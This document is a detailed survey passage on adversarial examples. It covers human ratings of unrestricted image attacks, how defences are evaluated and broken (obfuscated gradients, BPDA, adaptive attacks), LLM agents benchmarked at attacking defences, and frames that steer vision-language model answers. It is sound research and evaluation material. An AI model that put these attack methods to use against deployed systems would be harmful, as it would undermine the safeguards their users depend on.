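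## Human judgement of whether an unrestricted attack is valid

A program can score a norm-bounded attack without anyone checking the images, because a small change usually doesn't alter the correct label. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos, includes a check of 200 questions whose videos contained adversarial noise. Three people judged each question, and the majority kept the original answer for 99.5% of the questions they could answer.

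An unrestricted attack may change much of an image, so people have to check whether the model is wrong or the image now shows something else.

People can judge what an attacked image shows and whether someone has altered it, and the two judgements are independent. An orange panda is still labelled a panda, though the image looks altered. If an attack generated a realistic gibbon in its place, the image would look unaltered but the correct label would change.

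### Is the label still right?

Early checks of whether altered images kept their labels used simple images. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 crowd workers viewed original and altered MNIST digits and could still recognise the overwhelming majority of the altered ones. In *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres* (2021), Naderi, Goli and Kasaei distorted digits and house numbers by moving three points in the image, and reported an average success rate of 93.5% in human evaluation.

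Attacks that use image generators are more likely to change an image's true class. *NatADiff* (2025) describes an attack that adds features of the wrong class while a diffusion model generates an image. Adding more of these features tended to improve the attack's scores, but after inspecting images by hand, the researchers chose a low setting to avoid images that showed both classes or had switched class.

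Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, adapted NatADiff to draw particular objects, such as one specific teapot. At a strong setting, the victim model gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.8% of the images. But some of the teapots had partly turned into ladybirds, rams or ambulances. Segmentation software found the intended object in both the clean and the attacked picture for only 306 of 600 pairs. The adapted generator often failed to draw the object even without an attack, so the attack didn't cause all of these failures. The 98.8% figure is hard to interpret until people have labelled the images.

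One unrestricted attack puts a second object in the background so that most of the changes fall on it. Three annotators labelled each of 5,400 attacked images, choosing among the intended object, the attacker's target and two unrelated labels. The majority chose the intended object for all but two images. However, the annotators had to name the "primary subject", so another label could also be correct. In a third of the images, the background object belonged to the target class, such as a castle behind a teapot, so a model that labels the image "castle" is not clearly wrong. Even before the attack, five ordinary networks ranked the target among their top five labels for about 36% of these images on average.

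### Does the image look altered?

SCOOTER is the most thorough study of appearance. Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings from 346 people in six experiments, one for each attack. Natural Color Fool, cAdv and SemAdv (Hosseini and Poovendran's uniform shift of hue and saturation) change colours. DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP use diffusion models, and AdvPP samples from the adversarial distribution of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik.

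The victim model was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist perturbations of 4/255. The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly. Fazlija and colleagues selected photographs with a single ImageNet object and no visible editing, which avoids ambiguity about the correct label.

Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful attacks, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They did not see the original for comparison. To take part, they had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Six extra images were used as attention checks, for example with an instruction to choose a particular answer, and anybody who failed two was excluded from the results.

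### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If people don't notice an attack, they should give its images about the same average rating as real photographs. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because its starting assumption is that there is no difference. A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect a difference.

Suppose a small study finds a gap of 0.4 points between real and attacked images, with a standard error of 0.35. The 95% confidence interval, about −0.3 to 1.1, includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the true gap could still be a whole point. A very large study might find a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02, which is statistically significant but too small to matter.

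An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is larger than some margin, and the researchers need enough evidence to reject it. Fazlija and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 points and used two one-sided tests, one for whether the gap is below 0.2 and one for whether it is above −0.2. An attack passes only if both are significant. At the usual 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, so the small study above would fail and the huge one would pass.

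To choose the margin, Fazlija and colleagues simulated 50 million groups of 50 participants for each colour attack. Across these groups, the average rating of real photographs differed from the overall average by at most about 0.2. The margin therefore reflects variation between groups of raters, not how much alteration a security guard would notice.

### No attack passed

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real photographs | Gap |
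|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.7 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.6 |
| SemAdv | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.1 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the equivalence margin, so there is little doubt that people could tell the sets of images apart. Failing the equivalence test alone would not prove this.

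The gap between the ratings of real and attacked images is a better measure than the rating of the attacked images alone, because convincing fakes also made people doubt the real photographs. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, participants rated real photographs lower than in the other experiments and took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19.

Natural Color Fool nearly always succeeded but produced the worst-looking images, while AdvPP produced the best-looking images but rarely succeeded. The attacks in between don't show a consistent trade-off between success rate and appearance. cAdv's images looked almost as bad as Natural Color Fool's, though it succeeded only a third as often. The comparison is slightly unfair because people rated only successful images. AdvPP had just 241 of these, and they may have been the ones that needed the least alteration. Each attack also ran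 at only one setting, so Natural Color Fool might produce better-looking images but succeed less often at a weaker setting.

### Can software replace the raters?

Automated image-quality metrics ranked the attacks in almost the reverse order of human judges. Fazlija and colleagues gave each attack points for its rank on eight metrics, for a maximum of 40. Natural Color Fool came first with 31, while AdvPP got 17 and ACA 11. On one of the metrics, a close relative of FID, Natural Color Fool's distance from the real photographs was 147 and AdvPP's was 1,865. Part of this gap may be due to sample size, since such distances tend to be larger for small sets, and Natural Color Fool had about 2,700 successful images while AdvPP had 241.

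Metrics that compare each image with its own original avoid that problem, but they did not match human ratings much better. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 such metrics, including LPIPS and SSIM. TOPIQ, the most consistent, had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, also did the rating task. It rated 96% of real photographs as real, and 89% to 95% of the images from SemAdv, cAdv, Natural Color Fool and DiffAttack as modified. It rated only 61% of ACA images and 29% of AdvPP images as modified. Its average rating for AdvPP was 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while the average human rating was −0.52. GPT-4o can therefore filter out obviously altered images, but people still need to check the ones it accepts. Newer models may do better. Rating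 all 2,966 images with GPT-4o would cost about $5, compared with $293 for a human study.

### How the 2021 ImageNet competition scored entries

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe a contest that used both kinds of scoring. About a hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool models they couldn't inspect. In the first two stages, software calculated

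$$100 \times \text{success rate} \times \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{\text{FID}}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2(\text{LPIPS} - 0.2)}$$

with FID capped at 200 and LPIPS kept between 0.2 and 0.7. An entry with an 80% success rate, an FID of 40 and an LPIPS of 0.3 would score $100 \times 0.8 \times \sqrt{0.8} \times \sqrt{0.8} = 64$. LPIPS measures the distance from the original, so it stopped teams from submitting difficult photographs they had found online.

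In the final, five people compared each successful image with its original. If most of them thought the meaning had changed, the image scored nothing. Otherwise it scored up to one point, based on their average rating of its quality. There were 5,000 images, so the maximum score was 5,000 points. The winning team, AdvRandom, scored 2,210 and the runner-up, GoodAdv, scored 2,114. GoodAdv's machine score in the second stage had been 57, lower than those of the teams that finished third and fourth.

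The organisers attribute GoodAdv's second place to the visual quality of its images, but AdvRandom calculated a lower average quality for GoodAdv's successful images (2.3 out of 5) than for its own (2.85). Given the final scores, these averages imply that GoodAdv fooled the model on about 92% of images and AdvRandom on about 78%.

The winning attack, AdvRandom, was norm-bounded. For each image, it tried $L_\infty$ budgets from 4 to 64 brightness levels and stopped at the smallest that fooled a separate set of models. Fazlija and colleagues later ran a seventh experiment on a related attack without a pixel limit. This attack had no access to the robust ResNet-50 and fooled it on only 108 images, or 3.6%. Fifty people gave those images an average score of −0.52, compared with 0.49 for real photographs, so this attack failed the equivalence test too.

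### Limits of the SCOOTER ratings

Attacks may have to make more visible changes to fool a robust victim model. Fazlija and colleagues noticed stronger colour changes than in the sample pictures from the original papers. They found almost no correlation between how real an image looked and how many of four other networks it fooled, and concluded that the ratings are not specific to one victim. But all the images were made to fool the robust model, so the result doesn't show how images made for a weaker one would look.

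Shaar and colleagues provide a rough comparison, because they made DiffAttack images using ordinary networks. Eight people judged 57% of these images to be original, compared with 91.5% of clean photographs. The study was very small and asked only for a yes-or-no answer.

The SCOOTER participants were also looking for changes. The study's title was a question about how good they were at detecting modified images, the instructions described unnatural colours and sharpened edges, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. This setup is suitable for testing attacks that have to get past a suspicious inspector, but casual viewers would probably notice less.

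Nobody asked the participants what the images showed. This matters most for ACA, whose images often only vaguely resembled the originals and showed the main object in an abstract form. Some of its successful attacks may be images that people would label differently or couldn't label at all.

### Which attackers need to go unnoticed?

The phone thief and the person pirating a boxing match don't need to hide their changes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) argues that adversarial examples are not imperceptible by definition. If they were, adversarial examples for people would be impossible, since changing a person's answer means changing what they perceive.

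In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), the attacker helps teachers by altering pictures in exercises so that students can't use AI to cheat. Students may notice the alteration as long as they can still answer the question. Three annotators compared 300 altered pictures with the originals, and 97.8% of their decisive judgements were that both had the same answerable content. People's answers also passed an equivalence test, with a margin of 0.05, for how often they chose the wrong answer that the alteration was meant to make the AI give.

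Other attackers can make visible changes but need to avoid suspicion. *SteeringFrames* (2026) describes decorative frames around photographs that steer the answers of vision-language models. Fifteen volunteers chose the more suspicious image in each pair they saw. When a pair contained one of the new frames and an image from an earlier attack, they chose the earlier attack 94% of the time. A framed photograph would score poorly on a scale from "modified" to "real", but it may still meet the needs of an attacker with a non-suspicious action space.

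Even attackers who need a change to go unnoticed can't rely on a norm budget to hide it. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people looking for perturbations flagged 42% of one attack's images at a budget of 16 brightness levels and 27.4% at 8. In a separate comparison at 16 levels, they flagged 84% of one attack's images and about 30% of another's.

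How long people look also matters. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), an attack on shopping recommendations, showed 100 volunteers each pair of images for five seconds, about as long as shoppers typically look at a product. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) used two seconds per picture. SCOOTER had no time limit, and its participants spent an average of six to eight seconds on each image.

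## Testing defences against norm-bounded attacks

Defences against norm-bounded attacks take little work to test, because nobody has to check the images, but the tests have often been wrong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. The two approaches that have held up best are adversarial training, which has survived years of attempts to break it, and randomised smoothing, which comes with a proof of robustness.

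### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Athalye and colleagues write the version by Mądry and colleagues as a min–max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. For a deep network, the training approximates the inner problem with PGD:

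1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run a few steps of PGD on each image, using the model's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. Go on to the next batch, and compute new attacks, because the weights have changed.

With seven PGD steps, each update of the weights takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem has an exact solution. Write the label as $y = \pm 1$, so that the classifier is right when $y \, w^\top x$ is positive. The best attack lowers this number by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss at

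$$y \, w^\top x - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and one pixel's value averages 0.3 above its midpoint in one class and 0.3 below it in the other. An attacker can only reduce that 0.3 to 0.2, so the pixel is still useful. A second pixel's value averages just 0.05 above or below its midpoint. It helps on clean images, especially if there are hundreds like it, but an attacker can push its average to 0.05 on the wrong side. Adversarial training therefore moves the model's weight on the second pixel towards zero. Losing this weak evidence is one reason to expect the model to be less accurate on clean images.

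Athalye and colleagues attacked Mądry's CIFAR-10 network and reduced its accuracy to 47% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, about what Mądry's team had reported. They noted that adversarial training was hard to scale to ImageNet and that training against $L_\infty$ attacks gave only limited protection in other norms. Researchers have since largely solved the scaling problem. But adversarial training still provides no proof of robustness, so a better attack could always lower the measured accuracy.

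### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues published the best-known version in 2019. It works with any base classifier $f$, though in practice designers train $f$ on noisy images so that it can still recognise them:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
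2. Have the base classifier label every copy.
3. Output the most common label.

An attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. To make this exact, let $p$ be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. After the attack, the winning label's probability is at least

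$$\Phi\!\left( \Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} \right)$$

The worst case for the defender is a base classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, because its errors then lie exactly where the shift makes noisy copies more common. The label still wins if this probability is above one half, which is true as long as the expression in the brackets is positive. The certified radius, the distance within which the prediction provably can't change, is therefore

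$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, so $R$ is about 0.58. An attacker with the usual $L_2$ budget of 0.5 could reduce the winning label's share of the vote from 99% to about 63%, but no further. At $p = 0.9$ the radius is only 0.32. More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers $p$.

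Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from samples and takes a statistical lower bound. Even if every copy gets the same label, the defender needs at least 688 copies to justify a bound of 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. Classifying one image with a certificate is therefore hundreds of times slower than usual.

### What a certificate promises

The certificate in the example guarantees that no perturbation with an $L_2$ length below 0.58 will change the smoothed classifier's label for this image, apart from a small chance that the sampling was misleading. The guarantee applies to any attack within this bound, including attacks that haven't been invented yet.

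A randomized smoothing certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same within a given radius, but the label may be wrong. If the smoothed classifier labels a cat as a dog, it will give the same wrong label everywhere inside the radius. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. The certificate applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, so a single run of the base classifier on a clean copy has no guarantee.

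The strength of a guarantee also depends on the norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, the certificate in the example guarantees protection against $L_\infty$ attacks only up to $0.58/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.0105$, or 2.7 brightness levels, which is a third of the usual budget. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the limit is less than half a level.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that one valid counterexample inside a certified radius refutes the certificate. For a smoothed classifier, such a counterexample would mean an error in the proof, an error in the code, or an unlucky sample.

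### The best results on RobustBench

Certified figures and figures from attacks aren't interchangeable, and most published robust accuracies come from attacks. As of May 2026, these were the best models in the collection that Croce and colleagues distribute with RobustBench. (CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.)

| Dataset and budget | Model design | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
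|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 |

Undefended reference models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in the same tables, have a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

The top-ranked model is the one by Bartoldson and colleagues, for which people also found the successful attack images hard to label. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it as first on CIFAR-10. Its record is about two years old. The ranking's 98 robust models for $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 dated from 2018 to 2024 when Bunzel surveyed it in *VanillaBench* (2026), so the top of that table appears not to have changed since. Before that, progress was steady. The best models of 2019 in the collection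 reached about 60%, those of 2020 about 66% and those of 2023 about 71%, helped by larger networks and extra training images, many from diffusion models.

Bunzel ranks a different model first, a version of WideResNet-94-16 called MeanSparse, with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues give it 73.10%, which is low enough to put it second. They aim to report the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has achieved against each model, so someone has probably found an attack that works better on MeanSparse than AutoAttack does.

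Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than undefended ones. Bunzel found undefended networks with exactly the same design for 41 of the CIFAR-10 models, and the robust versions were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average. For 30 ImageNet models, the gap was 8.5 points. The gaps grow to 12 and 18 points when robust models are compared with the best undefended model of any design, but much of that comes from differences in design and training data.

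A ranking at one budget can also mislead. Suppose model A is 70% accurate at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255, while model B is 65% accurate at 8/255 and 35% at 16/255. RobustBench would rank A first, but someone worried about larger perturbations should prefer B. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that such reversals are common. Changing the budget moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places under $L_2$ and all ten ImageNet models by at least two places under $L_\infty$.

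Scionis and colleagues also object that AutoAttack doesn't indicate how close it has come to the worst case. They assembled sets of attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, and gave more queries to the attacks that contributed most. On 13 defences that they hadn't used to choose the attacks, these sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 for $L_2$, on all 13 for $L_1$ with a larger query budget, and on up to ten for $L_\infty$. They measured performance by closeness to the smallest perturbations that any attack in their pool found, so even smaller successful perturbations could exist.

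### Obfuscated gradients

AutoAttack and PGD mostly follow gradients, so a defence can look robust because it spoils the gradient. The adversarial examples are still inside the ball, but the usual attacks can't find them. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients. In 2018 they examined nine uncertified defences, all claimed to be secure against a white-box attacker, that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, identified three causes of the effect, and devised a way round each.

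Shattered gradients come from an operation that has no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Both 0.43 and 0.431 become 0.4, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attacker can get around this by replacing the rounding with a differentiable approximation, but only when computing the gradient. They run the image through the real defence to get the output, then compute the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged, using the classifier's slope at 0.4. If that slope is positive, they keep raising the pixel until it passes 0.45 and the defence rounds it to 0.5. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack needs more steps.

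Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues, who designed it, reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of 0.031, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by replacing each jump between 0 and 1 with a gradual ramp in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 30% with it. Adversarial training alone would have given about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. The combined model had trained on a weak attack and had learned to resist only that one.

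A second cause is randomness. If a defence changes the image or the network at random each time, a gradient computed from one draw may be useless for the next. The attacker can follow the average gradient over several draws instead:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here each $t_i$ is one random draw of the defence's transformation. Attackers use the same averaging to make stickers that work from many angles. Xie and colleagues had proposed randomly resizing each ImageNet photograph and placing it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which allows 12,528 arrangements. They considered an attack on so many arrangements computationally impossible, but an attacker can average over a random sample instead of trying them all. This reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted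 an attack as successful only if the model got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Another defence, which switched off neurons at random, also fell to zero accuracy when the attack averaged over ten draws per step.

Finally, gradients can vanish or explode when a defence processes the image through a long loop before classifying it. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it is left. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it becomes nearly 14,000 times larger. One solution is to search only among images that the loop would not change. If a defence replaces each image with the closest one a generator can produce, the attacker can search over the generator's latent code, since an image that the generator made is already the closest one it can produce.

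Attackers can also use a stand-in for the whole loop. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean up each image before classifying it, and its designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by skipping the loop on the backward pass. Of the seven defences they broke, only Defense-GAN, a similar method for MNIST, was broken partially, with an attack success rate of 45%. They found digits that would defeat a version that projected images onto the generator perfectly, but the real version's imperfect projection happened to interfere with the attack.

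These three causes explain RobustBench's unusual admission rules. Croce and colleagues exclude defences that have generally zero gradients, use any randomness or run an optimisation loop on each image. They say that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without being much more robust. They name Cohen and colleagues' method as an exception because it is random but its robustness can be proved.

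### Hardness inversion and other warning signs

Gilmer and colleagues use the term hardness inversion for results in which a defence seems more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. The defence can't be more robust against the stronger attacker, who could always copy the weaker one. The usual explanation is that the search used for the stronger attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

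Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% against a white-box attack and 67% against images transferred from another model. A white-box attacker could have used those transferred images too, so the true white-box accuracy was at most 67%. The same reasoning applies if a model looks more accurate under untargeted attacks than under targeted ones.

Defences with flawed evaluations were still being published in 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) finds that SABRE, a defence from a 2024 security conference, had higher reported accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under a single step of FGSM. SABRE's original evaluation also included no adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

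An evaluation is also suspect if random sampling, with as many as 100,000 samples, finds errors in a ball where a gradient attack finds none, or if accuracy doesn't fall as the budget grows. Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a reported result is wrong. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini discusses a paper that reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. The model must give all of these squares the same label, so its accuracy can be only about 10%.

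Software can run some of these checks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing tool, compares white-box and black-box results before its main tests and uses a gap of 0.15 as its threshold. But passing such checks is weak evidence, because a poor attack can produce a smooth, plausible curve, and a paper that reports few numbers gives readers little to check.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

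After 2018, researchers followed the advice to design attacks specifically against their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers did so in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They broke all thirteen of the recent defences they tested, which came from the three main machine-learning conferences and were chosen to illustrate different ideas. Under these attacks, most of the defences were no more robust than an ordinary model. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

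One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to spoil gradients. After each layer, it keeps about the largest tenth of the outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer has three outputs, 5.1, 5.0 and 0.3, and keeps only the largest. The next layer receives 5.1, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image makes the outputs 5.0, 5.1 and 0.3, the next layer receives 0, 5.1 and 0 instead. Such switches happen throughout the network, so the loss jumps as the image changes.

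Xiao and colleagues, who designed the defence, reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found several weaknesses in the evaluation. The gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. The only black-box test transferred images from a separately trained copy, which is often a weak attack because two copies with the same design can represent images quite differently. Nobody had tried a black-box attack that queries the model itself.

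They proceeded in stages:

1. They ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss went up and down, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance.
2. They plotted the difference between the right class's score and the next highest along a random direction. It formed a series of flat stretches with sudden jumps, even though the largest change to the image was only 0.1%. The gradient was correct on each flat stretch but gave no information about the next jump.
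3. They guessed that the loss still had an overall trend, and that comparing points further apart would reveal it.
4. At each step of a new attack, they estimated the average slope around the current image from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, in pairs of opposite sign.
5. They took 100 such steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

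The attack needs about two million evaluations of the model per image, far more than a normal test uses. But Athalye and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, since slowing attacks down does not make a defence more robust. Here too, the defence had ruined adversarial training, which would have given reasonable accuracy by itself.

A different mistake undid a detector called The Odds are Odd. It adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the scores change too much, and its designers claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks. PGD produces images with abnormally high confidence, while Carlini and Wagner's attack produces images so close to the boundary that noise tips them over. Both look suspicious to the detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and changed the attacked image until its scores matched:

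$$\min_{x'} \; \| Z(x') - Z(x_t) \|_2^2$$

where $x_t$ is the ordinary image and $Z$ gives the scores. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none. The earlier evaluation had averaged over noise too, but while maximising the wrong loss. Even a perfect optimiser would have failed, because the images it was looking for were exactly the kind that the detector rejects.

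Tramèr and colleagues didn't need any new techniques for the thirteen attacks. They think many evaluations fail because researchers reuse an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence instead of working out how to attack their own. No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

### Language-model agents as attackers

In 2025 Carlini and colleagues measured how far agents built on language models could automate the testing of defences. Their benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, contains 75 defences. Of these, 24 come from a self-study course, whose makers rewrote published defences to be short and easy to analyse. The other 51 are research code as its authors or other programmers released it. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code, but could get the code to run for only 46.

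The agent received the code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and had to produce attacked versions of the images. It succeeded if these reduced the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. General-purpose coding agents did not break any of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that worked through four tasks: run the defended model, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend that attack to PGD.

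Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences, or 75%, but only about 13% of the real ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, broke 13 of the simplified defences and 11 of the 51 real ones, or 21%, the best result on real code. It got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable and attacked 13 successfully with FGSM. When a defence obfuscated its gradients, the agent never managed to fix the problem. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

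Much of the difficulty came from messy code. Lack of expert knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since giving the agent a published attack on the same defence barely helped. Models have changed a great deal since then, so these figures can't be used to judge what agents can do in late 2026.

### A procedure for a credible evaluation

A defence is credible only if no attack within its threat model works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls showing this a "negative goal". No finite set of tests can establish it, but the failures above suggest a sensible order for testing.

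1. State the norm, the budget, the attacker's knowledge and the claimed accuracy, and release the code and the trained model. An attack in a different norm or with a larger budget may be interesting, but it doesn't refute the claim.
2. Run the complete AutoAttack, and report accuracy on clean images beside that of an undefended model of the same design.
3. Plot accuracy against the budget until it reaches zero, and investigate any hardness inversion before going further.
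4. Design an attack for the finished defence. Include every component that affects the output, use a loss that really measures success, replace any step that blocks the gradient and average over any randomness. Add an attack that uses only queries. If the defence changes afterwards, repeat this step.
5. Test the attack too. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) does this on a modified version of the defence, with a task whose difficulty the tester can adjust. If the attack does little better there than random guessing, its failure against the real defence means nothing.
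6. Measure the finished images. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, one published attack had a nominal limit of 8/255, but its code allowed changes of up to 160/255. The defence was much less broken than it had seemed.
7. Combine the attacks image by image. If one attack fools 40 images out of 100 and another fools 40 different ones, each leaves 60% accuracy, but the robust accuracy is at most 20%.
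8. Compare the result with adversarial training alone. A defence that adds complexity and ends up below that baseline has made the model worse.

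## Defending against attacks outside the norm ball

A defence can pass all of these tests and still be robust in only one norm ball. Its robustness claim does not cover rotation, recolouring or perturbations bounded in another norm. Engstrom and colleagues found that training against $L_\infty$ noise gave almost no protection against rotation. The obvious remedy is to train against more kinds of attack.

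### Training against several attacks at once

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255. Its accuracy under that attack was 71.0%. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and an $L_1$ perturbation of about 7.8, and to 8.7% when the choice was between the $L_\infty$ attack and a small rotation and shift.

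They then trained networks on several attacks together. They ran every attack on each training image and trained either on the most damaging result or on all of them. Training on the most damaging result usually did slightly better. It reached 61.1% accuracy against $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks. Networks trained separately for each attack reached 71.0% and 66.2%, so the ceiling for a single network with no trade-off was 66.2%. Against $L_\infty$ attacks and rotations it reached 65.7%, where the ceiling was 71.0%. Covering a second attack therefore lowered accuracy by about five points, a small loss compared with a drop to 16.4% or 8.7%.

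On MNIST, a network trained against $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks together did much worse and was right only about half the time. It had learned to ignore pixel values below the $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an $L_\infty$ attacker can't raise them far enough to matter. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ attacker can push a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow towards those changes. Adversarial training had by itself produced obfuscated gradients, which made the network look robust during training because the training attacks used gradients. Attacks that didn't use gradients showed that it wasn't robust.

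Some of the trade-off may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals $y$ most of the time. Each of $d$ weak features follows a bell curve with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.02$, their sum alone gives the right label about 98% of the time. Now consider two attackers:

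- An $L_\infty$ attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ shifts every weak feature, so that their means become $-y\eta$. The strong feature hardly moves.
- An $L_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 reverses the strong feature and leaves the weak ones alone.

A positive example after the $L_\infty$ attack looks exactly like a negative example after the $L_1$ attack. Both have a strong feature that mostly points to $+1$ and weak features that point to $-1$. No classifier can tell them apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always answering $+1$. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images are far more complicated, so their proof makes a trade-off plausible for photographs but does not establish one.

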